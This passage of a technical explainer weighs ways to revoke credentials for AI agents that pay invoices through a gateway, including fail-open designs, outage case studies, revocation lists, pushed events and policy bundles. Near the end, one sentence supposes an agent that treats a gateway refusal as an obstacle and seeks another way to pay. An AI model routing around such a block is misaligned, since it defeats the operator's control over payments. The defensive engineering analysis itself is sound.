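Azure had a surge of this kind on 3 February 2026. The day before, an automated job had wrongly blocked access to Microsoft storage accounts that held software for new virtual machines. As engineers restored access, the backlog of work caused a spike in traffic to the service behind managed identities, the accounts Azure gives to software. The service failed in the East US region at 00:08 UTC. Automatic rerouting then retried the failed requests too aggressively in West US, and the service failed there too.

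Microsoft added capacity twice, and retries overwhelmed it both times. At 03:55 engineers began removing all traffic so that the servers could recover, and at 04:25 they started letting it back gradually. Customers in the two regions had trouble getting identity tokens for almost six hours, until 06:05, although the storage fault had ended by 00:30. A company that shortens token lifetimes to speed up revocation increases both the normal rate of renewals and the share of agents that will need a new token as soon as the issuer recovers.

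### Refusing calls or letting them through

When the gateway can't get the information it needs to decide on a call, it can either refuse the call (failing closed) or allow it (failing open).

If the invoice gateway fails closed, a 43-minute outage stops about 13 million calls. Suppliers get their money late, and tasks may stop halfway, with an invoice marked as approved but not paid. Failing closed also lets an attacker stop every agent by overloading the policy service.

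If the gateway fails open, the damage depends on what it still has to check.

| What the gateway has | What it lets through if it fails open |
|---|---|
| A reference token and no stored answer | Any string, including an invented one, with no payment limit to apply |
| A reference token and an earlier answer from the issuer | Agents revoked since that answer, within the limits it gave |
| A signed inline token | Agents revoked since the token was issued, within its limits and until it expires |

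In the first case, the gateway has no access control, because it cannot distinguish agent 0417's token from 22 random characters. In the third, it can still check the signature, the $500 cap and the supplier list, and only loses the ability to detect a revocation. A company that wants to fail open safely therefore has a reason to use signed tokens even if its gateway normally introspects them.

In this third case, if the manager has revoked one agent out of 1,000, failing open lets that agent make about 13,000 calls in 43 minutes, while failing closed stops about 1,000 times as many. These counts can understate the risk of failing open, because an attacker who controls the revoked agent has a reason to cause an outage.

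The attacker could flood the issuer from other machines. With reference tokens, the attacker could also flood it through the gateway by sending thousands of invented strings, because the gateway has to check each one with the issuer. Once the issuer stops responding, a gateway that fails open accepts the revoked agent's real token again. Browsers that accepted certificates when they couldn't complete the revocation check had the same weakness.

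A time limit reduces this risk. For example, a gateway can introspect the token at every call, reuse the last answer for up to 5 minutes if it gets no response, and then fail closed. Unlike a gateway that relies on expiry alone, it can distinguish a revocation from an outage, because the issuer returns `"active": false` for a revoked token and sends nothing during an outage.

| | 5-minute inline token, renewed after 2.5 minutes | Introspection at every call, with 5 minutes' grace if there is no answer |
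|---|---|---|
| Outage an active agent survives | 2.5 to 5 minutes | About 5 minutes |
| Revocation latency when the issuer is up | Up to 5 minutes | Next call |
| Revocation latency if lookups fail just after the revocation | Up to 5 minutes | Up to 5 minutes |
| Load on the issuer from 1,000 agents | 7 requests a second | 5,000 requests a second |

With the grace period, surviving longer outages no longer means slower revocation in normal operation. The trade-off returns only when a revocation coincides with an outage, which seldom happens by chance but which an attacker can arrange. The grace period requires about 750 times as many requests to the issuer.

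For this to work, the gateway has to measure the 5 minutes from the issuer's last real answer, because restarting the clock at each reuse would let the grace period run forever. It also has to store negative answers. If it keeps only the last `"active": true`, an attacker whose agent has just been refused could take down the issuer and regain access using the older answer.

### Three outages in 2025

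Google, Cloudflare and Amazon Web Services (AWS) each had an outage in 2025 that affected services for checking identity or permissions. The table draws on a short incident report by Google (2025), *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025* (Hartman and Desai, 2025) and AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025).

| | Google Cloud, 12 June | Cloudflare, 12 June | AWS, 19–20 October |
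|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | A faulty quota policy | The failure of a central data store, partly hosted by another cloud provider | A fault in the system that publishes a database's network addresses |
| Duration | 3 hours | About 2.5 hours | Nearly 3 hours for the database, and 14.5 for all the main effects |
| What failed | API requests in every region | All identity-based logins to Access, its login service, and other services | Many requests for temporary credentials, many console logins and launches of virtual machines |
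| What continued | Existing virtual machines and data streams | Some sessions with valid tokens, and logins with service tokens | Existing virtual machines |
| Direction of failure | Closed | Mostly closed, by design | Mostly closed |

Google passes each API request through a program called Service Control, which checks policies and usage limits. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reprints Google's full report on an outage that affected Ventrata. On 29 May, Google had added a check to Service Control, and a bug in that check would crash the program if a policy contained blank fields. The first such policy was added on 12 June at about 10:45 Pacific time. Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed repeatedly in every region.

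Engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes and finished turning off the new check within 40. Most regions recovered soon after, but in the largest ones the restarting programs overloaded a database by all reading from it at once, because Service Control had no randomised backoff to spread out the requests. Recovery in us-central1 took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

Google plans to make Service Control fail open, so that it can still serve requests if one of its checks fails. That is reasonable for quotas, because the worst result is that a customer exceeds its allowance for a few hours. The report does not specify which checks will fail open, and failing open would be much riskier for a check on whether a caller has permission to read someone's data.

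Google also plans to roll out changes to global data gradually, with time to detect mistakes, even when the business needs them everywhere almost immediately. This protects against faulty policies but would delay a revocation sent the same way. A company could roll out rule changes slowly but revoke a single agent quickly, because a mistaken revocation would stop only that agent.

Cloudflare's outage began three minutes after Google's, and Cloudflare blamed a provider it did not name. Many Cloudflare services keep their settings in Workers KV, a database with a central store and copies in each of Cloudflare's locations. When the central store failed, about 90% of requests to Workers KV failed too, and nearly all the successful ones used local copies. Until earlier that year, Cloudflare had spread the data across more than one provider. It switched to a single provider partly because the providers'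 copies had become inconsistent, as it explained in *Redesigning Workers KV for increased availability and faster performance* (2025), and accepted the higher risk as temporary.

Cloudflare's authenticated DNS service, which looks up internet addresses, behaved as the formula for remaining token life predicts. Users with an active session and a valid token were unaffected, but those who needed a new session or token could not get one. On Cloudflare's web proxy, existing users lost their connections too, because the proxy looks up each user's identity and device state. Cloudflare had designed the proxy to fail closed so that nobody could bypass a customer's rules.

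Agents may have fared better than people that day. Access logins based on a user's identity failed, but programs could still log in with a service token or a certificate. Hartman and Desai don't explain the difference. Presumably, checking a token or certificate didn't require the user records that Workers KV could no longer supply.

Cloudflare did let one check fail partly open. Turnstile tests whether a website's visitor is human and gives those who pass a token that should work only once. To avoid blocking real visitors, engineers switched off the part that depended on the failed database. Until they restored it, anyone with a valid token could reuse that token, though bots still couldn't pass the test to get one. A payment gateway that skipped its record of used proofs during an outage would similarly risk paying an invoice twice.

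### When an expired credential prolongs an outage

The AWS outage began late on 19 October in Northern Virginia, when two copies of a program that updates network addresses interfered with each other and left DynamoDB, a database that many AWS services use, without an address. The Security Token Service, which issues temporary credentials, had errors for about an hour and a half, recovered, and had errors again for another hour and a half the next morning because of a related fault. Virtual machines that were already running stayed healthy throughout, but AWS does not say whether temporary credentials issued before the outage kept working.

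In AWS's data warehouse service, Redshift, expiring credentials caused a much longer failure. Some machines in customers' clusters could not refresh their credentials before they expired. Redshift's automation treated these machines as broken and tried to replace them. The part of AWS that starts new machines was also failing, so the clusters got stuck mid-replacement and customers could not query them. DynamoDB was back in less than three hours, but AWS did not finish restoring these clusters until more than 28 hours after the outage began.

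An agent platform could make the same mistake by treating an expired token as a crashed agent. If it deletes the agent and starts a new one, it loses a working agent and still has no token for the replacement. Pausing the agent until the issuer recovers would be better.

AWS's servers for managing virtual machines also had trouble recovering. They keep track of physical machines through leases, which are records they must renew every few minutes. By the time DynamoDB returned, most leases had expired or were about to, and there were so many to renew that each attempt timed out before it finished. The failed attempts went back into the queue. Engineers had to limit new work and restart servers to clear the queues, and they restored the last lease three hours after the database had recovered. A token issuer could get into the same state if its queue became so long that agents' requests timed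 out before the issuer reached them.

A smaller failure on the same night shows how hard it is to predict what depends on a permission service. The fault was in Virginia, but Redshift customers in every AWS region were unable to run queries as centrally managed users for about an hour and a half, because Redshift looked up those users' groups through a server there. Customers who used accounts stored in their own clusters were unaffected.

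The other failure was in the AWS Support Center, where customers report problems. AWS had designed it to keep working if its source of account data stopped responding. Instead, the source kept responding with invalid data, and the Support Center locked out legitimate customers. An introspection endpoint that has lost part of its database can cause a similar lockout by returning `"active": false` for valid tokens. The gateway's grace period would not help, because it starts only when the endpoint doesn't respond. The gateway could, however, raise an alarm if the issuer suddenly reported most of the fleet's tokens as inactive.

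### High availability from slightly old data

A central permission service can be reliable. Zanzibar, the system that checks permissions for Google services including Drive, Calendar and YouTube, answered more than 99.999% of requests over three years, at a load of more than 10 million requests a second (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019). If the invoice company's policy service did as well, it would add less than half a minute of downtime a month to the payment tool, instead of 43 minutes.

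For this figure, Pang and colleagues count a request as answered if the response arrives within 5 seconds, or within 15 if the request needs very recent data. To measure this, they replay a sample of real requests, leaving out requests with shorter deadlines and requests from services that exceed their quota. Zanzibar might be less reliable for a gateway that gives up after one second, although it normally answers in about 10 milliseconds or less.

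Zanzibar achieves this by keeping full copies of its data in more than 30 locations and answering most requests from the nearest one. A check against the latest data could require a request to another continent, which would fail if the connection between regions failed. So Zanzibar usually checks against slightly older data. Each server regularly works out the minimum age at which data is almost always available locally, and uses data of that age. Pang and colleagues don't give a fixed figure for this age, but they treat data more than 10 seconds old as normally available in every region.

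Zanzibar's designers were mainly concerned about one risk of old data, which they call the "new enemy" problem. Suppose Alice removes Bob's access to a document and then asks Charlie to add confidential text to it. If Zanzibar checks Bob's access against a copy of the permissions from before his removal, he can read the new text.

Zanzibar prevents this with a timestamp called a zookie:

1. Alice removes Bob, and Zanzibar records the time of the change.
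2. Charlie saves the new text. The document service asks Zanzibar whether he may, and Zanzibar checks this against its latest data.
3. Zanzibar returns a zookie with the time of that check, which must be later than Bob's removal. The document service stores it with the new text.
4. Bob tries to open the document. The document service sends the zookie with its request, and Zanzibar must use data at least as recent as the zookie. That data includes Bob's removal, so Zanzibar refuses.

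Most documents haven't changed in the last few seconds, so their zookies are old and any nearby copy of the data is recent enough. In the week that Pang and colleagues examined, requests with zookies more than 10 seconds old outnumbered the rest by about 100 to 1. Only requests with newer zookies often needed a slower trip to another region.

Google therefore accepts slightly old permissions when someone reads existing content but requires the latest ones when someone changes it. The invoice gateway could likewise accept slightly old permissions for reading invoices and require the latest ones for paying them. During a network failure between regions, agents could probably keep reading invoices while payments waited.

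If Zanzibar can't answer, the Google services that use it fail closed, meaning they have to refuse access. They stay available because this rarely happens.

Even with the zookie, Bob may keep access for a few seconds to text that was there before his removal. This usually does little harm, because he could have read that text earlier. Those seconds could matter more with a hijacked agent, which may be reading the old invoices for the first time. When Alice removes Bob, Zanzibar returns a zookie for that change, and any later check that includes it must take his removal into account, even for old text. But the invoice gateway could include such a zookie only if someone had sent it there after the manager revoked the agent.

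## Can revocation lists and pushed events avoid a lookup on every call?

A gateway can check inline tokens offline and still detect revocations before the tokens expire, if the issuer sends it updates separately from the agents' calls. The issuer can publish a revocation list that gateways download every few seconds, or send a message each time the manager revokes access. Either way, the gateway checks each call against a copy of the revocations in its own memory, so no call has to wait for the issuer. But the copy goes out of date if updates stop arriving, and the company has to decide in advance what the gateway should do then.

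### Legant's three tiers

Legant, an open-source authorisation server for AI agents, issues signed JWTs that contain limits such as a maximum amount and expire after 5 minutes by default. Each service that accepts these tokens chooses one of three ways to detect a revocation.

| Tier | What the service checks | Longest delay | What it needs at call time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The issuer's database, at every call | Until the next call | The database |
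| B | A signed list of revoked tokens, downloaded at intervals | The download interval plus up to 5 seconds | Nothing |
| C | The token's expiry time | 5 minutes | Nothing |

Tier A works like uncached introspection, and the service refuses a call if the database returns an error or has no record of the token. Tier B is a revocation feed. For the invoice agents, one edition of the feed might look like this after decoding:

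```
{
  "iss": "https://auth.example.com",
  "iat": 1791363690,
  "exp": 1791363750,
  "ver": 42,
  "jtis": ["tok-8f2a61", "tok-c417d0"]
}
```

The last field lists the serial numbers of revoked tokens that have not yet expired. Legant signs the feed with the same key it uses for tokens, so the gateway does not have to trust a new one. For each call, the gateway checks the token's signature and expiry as usual, then refuses the call if the token's serial number is on the list. The gateway never uses the list to grant access.

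An attacker who controls the network could send the gateway an older edition, signed before the revocation. To prevent this, each edition has a version number, `ver`, that rises over time, and the gateway rejects any edition with a lower number than the one it has. A gateway that has just restarted may have no earlier number to compare against, but each edition also expires one minute after Legant signs it.

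Legant reuses a stored edition for up to 5 seconds, and its sample code downloads the feed every 10 seconds. In the worst case, the two delays add up:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:10:00 | Legant produces edition 42 |
| A moment later | The manager revokes agent 0417's token |
| 09:10:05 | The gateway downloads the stored copy of edition 42 |
| 09:10:15 | The gateway downloads a new edition, which lists the token |

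The agent keeps its access for 15 seconds and can make 75 calls in that time. Legant's project page gives a delay of about 10 seconds, which doesn't include the delay added by the stored copy.

The load on the issuer depends on the number of gateways, not the number of agents or calls. Ten gateways that each download the feed every 10 seconds together send one request a second, compared with 5,000 a second for uncached introspection.

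The feed also stays short, because tokens drop off the list when they expire. Its length is at most the revocation rate multiplied by the longest token lifetime. If the company revokes two tokens a minute, the list has about 10 entries when tokens last 5 minutes, but would have 3,360 if they lasted 28 hours. If the manager revokes all 1,000 agents at once and each has one token, the list has 1,000 entries, which take up about 50 KB after encoding with 36-character serial numbers.

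These are the project's own claims, and Legant offers no independent measurements. It also has a demonstration that replays the Salesloft Drift theft against one of its tokens, and it advertises that a single entry in the feed ends the thief's access. In the real case, 12 days passed between the first theft and the revocation, so the built-in limits and 5-minute lifetime of Legant's tokens would probably have done more than the feed to contain the thief.

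### When the feed stops arriving

By default, a gateway that cannot download the feed continues without it. A newly revoked agent then keeps its access until its token expires, as in Tier C. Legant's developers say the feed can miss a revocation but cannot stop a valid token from working.

An operator can instead set the gateway to refuse all calls when its copy of the feed is more than, for example, 30 seconds old. This limits how long a revoked agent can keep making calls during an outage, but it also makes every agent depend on the feed being reachable. Suppose the feed is unreachable for one minute and the gateway tries to download it every 10 seconds. The last successful download before the outage and the first one after it are 70 seconds apart, so the gateway accepts calls for the first 30 seconds and refuses them for the other 40.

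| Setting | Longest revocation delay, normally | Longest revocation delay if the source of news is cut off | Working time lost in a one-minute outage of that source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database lookup at every call | Until the next call | None, as all calls fail | 1 minute |
| Feed, carrying on when it is out of date | 15 seconds | 5 minutes | None |
| Feed, refusing calls after 30 seconds | 15 seconds | About 30 seconds | 40 seconds |
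| Expiry alone | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | None |

If the policy service's 43 minutes of monthly downtime came as one-minute outages, a gateway with the 30-second limit would refuse calls for about 29 minutes a month. If they came as a single outage, it would refuse calls for nearly all of the 43 minutes. The company therefore faces the same trade-off between surviving an outage and stopping a revoked agent, but it now depends on the 30-second limit instead of the token's remaining life. The company can change this limit without changing the tokens, and can set different limits for different services. For example, a gateway for reading invoices could keep accepting calls when the feed is out of date, while the payment gateway refused them.

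An attacker with a revoked agent would try to cut the gateway off from the feed. That is harder than overloading an introspection endpoint, because the feed is a signed file that any server can store and deliver. Several hosting companies could distribute copies, and none could alter the list. Each edition expires after a minute, so the copies only help while the issuer can still produce new ones.

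### One bit per token

Legant's feed uses its own format. The IETF is about to publish a standard one, *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026), designed for large numbers of tokens of many kinds. Version 21, dated June 2026, has passed technical review and is being edited for publication as an RFC.

When the issuer creates a token, it assigns the token a position in a numbered list and writes that position into the token:

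```
"status": {
  "status_list": {
    "idx": 417,
    "uri": "https://auth.example.com/statuslists/1"
  }
}
```

The list is a row of bits, one for each token. A 0 means the token is valid and a 1 means the issuer has revoked it. To check the token above, the gateway reads the bit at position 417. An issuer can instead use 2, 4 or 8 bits per token to record more kinds of status. With two bits it can mark a token as suspended, which would let the manager pause an agent while she investigates and then restore it without issuing a new token.

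The issuer compresses the list and signs it. A million tokens need a million bits, or 122 KB, before compression. If only a few tokens are revoked, the list consists mostly of long runs of zeros, which compress well. Serial numbers compress badly because they are random. If the issuer has revoked 1% of a million tokens and each serial number takes 16 bytes, listing them takes 10,000 × 16 bytes, or about 156 KB. Looker and colleagues measured both methods and got similar figures:

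| Share of 1 million tokens revoked | Compressed status list | Compressed list of serial numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 442 bytes | 1.6 KB |
| 1% | 13.7 KB | 157.7 KB |
| 10% | 67.6 KB | 1.5 MB |
| 50% | 122.1 KB | 7.6 MB |

For the invoice agents, either method produces a small file. If each of the 1,000 agents renews its token every 2.5 minutes, the issuer creates 24,000 tokens an hour. It could start a new bit list every hour and drop each list once its last token had expired. Each list would take 3 KB before compression. The bit list is more useful for long-lived credentials, such as digital identity documents, where revocations accumulate for years.

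Downloading the whole list also gives more privacy than introspection, because the issuer cannot tell which token the gateway is checking. However, outsiders may be able to estimate from the list how many tokens the company issues and how often it revokes them. Looker and colleagues suggest adding decoy entries to hide these numbers.

### How long a list stays usable

A status list can include two time limits. The `ttl` field is the number of seconds after which the gateway should check for a newer list, and the `exp` field is the time after which it must stop using the list it has. If an issuer set `ttl` to 10 seconds and `exp` to 5 minutes after signing, the gateway would refresh its copy every 10 seconds in normal operation. In an outage, it could keep using an old copy until 5 minutes after that copy was signed. This is similar to the grace period in the previous section, except that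 the issuer sets it for every gateway at once.

Once the list expires, the gateway can no longer determine the token's status, and Looker and colleagues advise refusing the token. This default is the opposite of Legant's. An issuer that wants agents to keep working through long outages can give the list a later expiry, but revoked agents will then keep working for longer too.

The revocation delay depends on when the gateway starts counting the 10 seconds. Suppose the issuer signs a new list every 10 seconds, starting at 09:10:00, and the manager revokes a token just after the first signing. If the gateway downloads the first list at 09:10:09 and counts from the download, it keeps that list until 09:10:19. The delay is almost 20 seconds, or 100 calls. If the gateway counts from the signing, it requests a new list at 09:10:10, which halves the delay. But all the gateways then send their requests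 at the same moment, so Looker and colleagues recommend counting from the download unless a service urgently needs the latest status.

Operators should not copy the draft's sample values. The sample list has a `ttl` of 12 hours and expires 7,000 days (about 19 years) after signing. With those settings and a long-lived token, a revoked agent could keep making 5 calls a second for at least 12 hours, or 216,000 calls. If its gateway could not download a new list, the agent could continue for years.

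Unlike Legant's, the format has no version number, so an attacker could replay an older list that has not expired. A gateway can prevent this by remembering the latest signing time it has seen and rejecting any list signed earlier.

### Two drafts for agents

Two individual Internet-Drafts from July 2026 apply these ideas to agents. Neither has any formal standing at the IETF.

Coetzee (2026), in *Transaction-Bound Authorization Tokens for Software and AI Agents (SPT-Txn)*, proposes a chain of three kinds of token. A root token sets the agent's maximum authority, delegated tokens narrow it, and a transaction token covers a single action and lasts for seconds. Any of these tokens can include a position in a status list. The gateway must check every position in the chain against lists it has already downloaded, because Coetzee forbids it to fetch status information while a call is waiting.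 If a list is missing, expired or unsigned, the gateway must refuse the call.

This rule keeps a slow status server from delaying payments, but the gateway must have the right lists before the agent calls. If the issuer starts a new list at 09:00 and the gateway hasn't downloaded it, every token on that list fails. The Token Status List standard defines an optional index of all the issuer's current lists. A gateway could check the index regularly and download new lists before any agent needs them.

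Most companies would probably put status entries only in the longer-lived tokens. A transaction token that lasts 10 seconds may expire before the next list comes out. If each of the invoice agents' 5,000 calls per second used a new transaction token with its own entry, the issuer would add 432 million entries a day, or 54 MB before compression. Revoking the root token blocks the whole chain anyway, because the gateway checks the root token's status at every call.

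Coetzee also requires the gateway's signed records to distinguish refusals caused by a failed check from those caused by an unreachable dependency. If the status lists expire overnight and all 1,000 agents stop, the operator will see thousands of refusals marked "unavailable" and know to look for an outage, which an introspection response of `"active": false` would not indicate.

*Portable Revocation Statements for Action-Bound Authorization Artifacts* (Schrock, 2026) instead uses a signed statement to record each revocation. The statement identifies what was revoked, who revoked it, when, and optionally why. A gateway that already has the revoker's public key can verify the statement offline. The statement also contains a hash of the authorised action, so nobody can use the revocation of one payment to block another with the same identifier.

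Because the signature protects the statement, the statement can reach the gateway by any route. If the issuer's servers were down, the manager could sign a statement on her own computer and have a colleague load it into the gateway by hand. Revocation is permanent in this scheme, so a statement never becomes too old to use.

A gateway with no revocation statement for agent 0417 cannot conclude that the agent is still authorised, because the manager may have signed one that never arrived. A hijacked agent would not deliver it. Schrock therefore requires a service to obtain separate, recent status evidence if it needs to know that an authorisation still stands, and mentions status lists as one possible source. Revocation statements can make a revocation easier to deliver or prove, but they cannot replace a feed.

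### Pushed events

The issuer can notify the gateway of a revocation immediately, instead of waiting for the gateway to download a list. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework defines a standard way for organisations to send each other these messages. The sender is called the transmitter and the recipient the receiver. Each message is a signed JWT called a security event token. The transmitter can send messages to the receiver's web address, or the receiver can collect them.

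A companion standard, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), defines types of event that should affect access during a session, such as the session being revoked, a user's credentials changing, or a device no longer meeting the company's security rules. If the manager revoked agent 0417, the issuer could send the gateway a session-revoked event identifying the agent. The gateway would then refuse all tokens issued to that agent before the event. Like a feed, this works with inline tokens and needs no lookup during a call.

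Legant's documentation calls instant offline revocation physically impossible without a round trip on every call. A pushed event may arrive in a fraction of a second, but the gateway can never rule out that a revocation is still in transit or lost.

Lost messages are a bigger problem for events than for lists. Every edition of a list repeats all the current revocations, so a gateway that misses one download catches up at the next. An event normally arrives only once, so if the gateway loses the one revoking agent 0417's token, perhaps by crashing just after confirming receipt, it will accept that token until it expires. The gateway therefore has to store each event safely before confirming receipt, and keep it for as long as any older token might still be valid. After a gap in the stream, it should get a full list of current revocations from the issuer.

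### How a gateway can detect a broken channel

Each edition of a revocation feed has a signing time, so the recipient can tell how old it is. With an event channel, a lack of events could mean that nobody has revoked anything or that the channel has failed. A company that revokes one agent a month might not discover a fault until it next needs to revoke one.

The Shared Signals Framework lets a receiver test whether events are still getting through. The receiver sends the transmitter a request containing a random string, and the transmitter returns the string in a verification event sent through the normal channel. If the event arrives, the channel is working. If it doesn't arrive in time, the gateway may also be missing revocations, and it can raise an alarm, switch to introspection or refuse payments.

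The interval between tests limits how long a fault can go unnoticed. Suppose the gateway runs a test every 30 seconds and waits up to 10 seconds for the event. If the channel fails just after a successful test, the gateway detects the fault 40 seconds later. A revoked agent could make 200 calls in that time. Polling a list every 30 seconds would give a similar worst case and use about as many requests. Pushed events shorten the delay only while the channel works, which is most of the time.

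A successful test also doesn't prove that the issuer sends every revocation. If a software fault at the issuer drops session-revoked events but not verification events, the gateway will still treat the channel as healthy. An operator could check the whole path by occasionally revoking a test agent and measuring how long the gateway takes to refuse it.

### Microsoft's continuous access evaluation

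Microsoft's continuous access evaluation (CAE) is the best-documented large deployment of this idea. Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID, issues tokens for Microsoft 365 services such as Exchange and SharePoint. Under CAE, Entra ID and these services send each other security events. According to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026), Microsoft released a public preview in October 2020 and made CAE generally available in January 2022.

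Microsoft first tried shortening token lifetimes, but found that this made its services less reliable and annoyed users without removing the risk. Tokens last an hour by default, but a client that supports CAE can instead get one that lasts up to 28 hours. If an administrator disables the user's account, for example, Entra ID sends an event to the services. At the user's next request, the service refuses the token and tells the client to get a new one. Entra ID then decides whether to issue it.

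| Change | Documented delay | Calls an agent could make at 5 a second |
|---|---|---|
| User moves to a blocked internet address | None | None |
| Account disabled, password changed or tokens revoked | Up to 15 minutes | 4,500 |
| Access policy or group membership changed | Up to 1 day, or 2 hours for some policy updates | 432,000, or 36,000 |
| Token expires | Up to 28 hours | 504,000 |

The first row has no delay because the service has its own copy of the location policy and can see the user's current address. The second depends on an event, which usually arrives within minutes. In the third, Microsoft has to copy the change to each service. For urgent policy changes, Microsoft advises administrators to revoke the user's sessions, because that triggers the faster event and forces the client to get a token under the new policy. A company that did the same for all 1,000 invoice agents would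 need an issuer that could handle all their token requests at once.

When access ends only when a token expires, longer-lived tokens let clients keep working through longer outages but make revocation slower. CAE allows long-lived tokens without slowing revocation. A client with a new token could work for more than a day without Entra ID, yet a revocation should take no more than 15 minutes. Microsoft's documentation for Power Platform, a set of tools for building business apps, also describes fewer token refreshes as improving resilience.

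Microsoft's claim that the longer lifetime does not weaken security is true only if the events arrive and the service acts on them. If a service misses an event, a thief can use a stolen token for up to 28 hours instead of one. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) warns that extended lifetimes "aren't necessarily good", and argues that Microsoft's own client programs should already be using CAE tokens wherever they can.

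If an administrator disables the wrong account, restoring access also takes time. After the account is enabled again, SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognise it, and Exchange takes 35 to 40 minutes.

Support for software that runs under its own identity, as many agents do, is much narrower. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* describes support only for requests to Microsoft Graph, its main programming interface for Microsoft 365 data. The feature covers applications that a company has built for its own use, if their developers opt in, but excludes managed identities, which many programs in Azure use. There are also fewer revocation events. Access is revoked when an administrator disables or deletes the application's identity, or when Microsoft detects that it is at high risk. Elsewhere, Microsoft says these tokens last 24 hours.

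If the invoice agents ran in Azure under managed identities, CAE would not cover them. Even if they used a supported type of identity, CAE would not protect payments made through the company's own gateway, because the gateway is not part of Microsoft Graph. To use pushed events there, the company would have to build a receiver for the gateway and find an issuer that could send events to it.

The agents would also have to handle a refusal correctly. Before CAE, a client could assume that its token would work until it expired. When Microsoft (2025) announced CAE for Azure DevOps, it told developers to prepare for earlier rejections. An agent that kept resending the rejected token would never recover, and one whose model treated the refusal as an obstacle might look for another way to make the payment.

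### Copying the policy to the gateway

Revocation feeds and events update a token's status, but they can't change a $500 limit in the token to $100. A company that keeps rules like this at the gateway instead can change them there.

Open Policy Agent, the policy engine that runs Rego rules, supports this through bundles, which are archives of rules and the data they use, such as spending limits and approved suppliers. A copy of the engine runs alongside each gateway and regularly downloads the latest bundle from a server. When an agent tries to pay an invoice, the engine evaluates the rules locally. The token only has to show which agent is calling and for whom, although it can contain an outer limit that the gateway also applies.

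By default, the engine waits a random one to two minutes between downloads. The new $100 limit therefore reaches every gateway within about two minutes, or 600 calls by each agent. The agents keep their existing tokens. The company can shorten the interval if it needs faster updates.

Bundles also suit lists that are too long for a token, such as 5,000 approved suppliers, because the gateway downloads the list only when something in the bundle changes.

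If the bundle server goes down, the engine continues to use the last bundle it activated. It can also save a copy to disk so that it still has rules if it restarts during the outage. The engine can therefore keep making policy decisions for agents however long the outage lasts. But a bundle has no expiry by default, unlike an inline policy, which expires with its token. A gateway that lost contact with the server in March could still be applying the March limit in October, and its responses to the agents would not show that the limit was out of date.

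The engine reports when it last downloaded a bundle successfully, so operators can set an alarm for this. They can also make the rules themselves expire. In the example below, the server writes the time of publication into each bundle and publishes a new one every minute, even if the rules haven't changed:

```
package agent

default allow = false

allow if {
  input.action == "pay_invoice"
  input.amount <= data.limits.pay_invoice
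  time.now_ns() - data.published_ns < 300 * 1000000000
}
```

The last condition blocks all payments once the bundle is more than 300 seconds old. A similar rule for reading invoices could omit this condition. As with a revocation feed, the age limit restricts how long the gateway can apply a withdrawn policy, but it makes payments depend on the server again.

Like a mutable policy reference, a bundle lets its publisher change every agent's rules. The engine can require a valid signature on each bundle, which protects against a compromised server but not against a mistake by the publisher. Google made such a mistake in June 2025, when a faulty quota policy reached every location at once. A company can try a new bundle on one gateway first, but the other gateways then receive the update later.

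| Change | Revocation list | Pushed event | Policy bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager revokes agent 0417 | Takes effect at the next download | Usually takes effect within seconds | Takes effect at the next download, if the bundle includes a list of blocked agents |
| She lowers the limit to $100 | Helps only if she revokes the old tokens | Helps only if she revokes the old tokens | Takes effect at the next download |
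| The company drops a supplier | Helps only if someone revokes the old tokens | Helps only if someone revokes the old tokens | Takes effect at the next download |
| The agents spend the last of the month's budget | Too slow to prevent overspending | Too slow to prevent overspending | Too slow to prevent overspending |

An exact spending total still needs a shared counter, and so do Legant's hourly limits on how often an agent may act. Legant checks those limits when it issues a token, because the service that receives the call does not have the shared count.

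## What happened when web certificates faced the same choice?

Web browsers have faced this choice since the 1990s. When someone opens a bank's website, the site sends the browser a certificate, a signed file that contains the site's name, its public key and an expiry date. The signature comes from a certificate authority (CA), an organisation that browser makers trust to check who controls a site. The browser verifies the signature with a key it already has, so it does not need to contact the CA.

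A certificate is therefore an inline credential, with the CA as its issuer and the browser as the enforcement point. A thief who copies the bank's private key can impersonate the bank until the certificate expires, unless the CA revokes it and the revocation reaches browsers. Certificates used to last one or two years, so CAs needed a way to cancel them before they expired.

### Revocation lists and online checks

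CAs first published certificate revocation lists (CRLs), which are signed lists of the serial numbers of revoked certificates that have not yet expired. A browser could download the CA's list and look for the site's certificate. APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026), a history of these methods by the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, includes a Let's Encrypt list from April 2026 with 1,562 entries. The list was valid for nine days, so a browser that kept its copy could miss a new revocation for that long.

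Other revocation lists were far longer, and *Is the Web Ready for OCSP Must-Staple?* (Chung, Lok and colleagues, 2018) notes that some reached 76 MB. Few people would wait for a browser to download that much to check one certificate, and browsers mostly skipped the lists.

The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) replaced the download with a lookup. The browser sends the certificate's serial number to the CA, which returns a signed status of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". A "good" status means less than `"active": true` does in token introspection, because it shows only that the CA has not revoked a certificate with that number, not that the CA ever issued one.

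An OCSP response could also be old. CAs usually took the status from their latest revocation list, and browsers could reuse a response until its stated expiry time. APNIC's example was valid for seven days. In 2018, Chung and colleagues found 11 OCSP servers whose responses were valid for more than a month, in one case for 1,251 days.

Lookups became faster. Researchers measured a median delay of 291 milliseconds in 2012, but by 2016 Zhu, Amann and Heidemann found a median of 20 milliseconds at a large university's internet connection. By then, most responses came from content delivery networks (CDNs), which keep copies of data on servers close to users.

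### Browsers that carried on without an answer

When an OCSP server did not respond, browsers generally failed open and accepted the certificate, a behaviour web engineers call soft-fail. If they had refused it, a fault at one CA could have blocked access to every site that used that CA's certificates.

Failing open made the check nearly useless against the attackers it was meant to stop. To impersonate a bank with a stolen key, an attacker has to redirect the victim's traffic, for example by running a café's wireless network, and can then also block the OCSP request. The browser gets no response and accepts the revoked certificate. Google's Adam Langley, quoted by APNIC, called online checks useless for this reason, and Chrome has not performed them since 2012.

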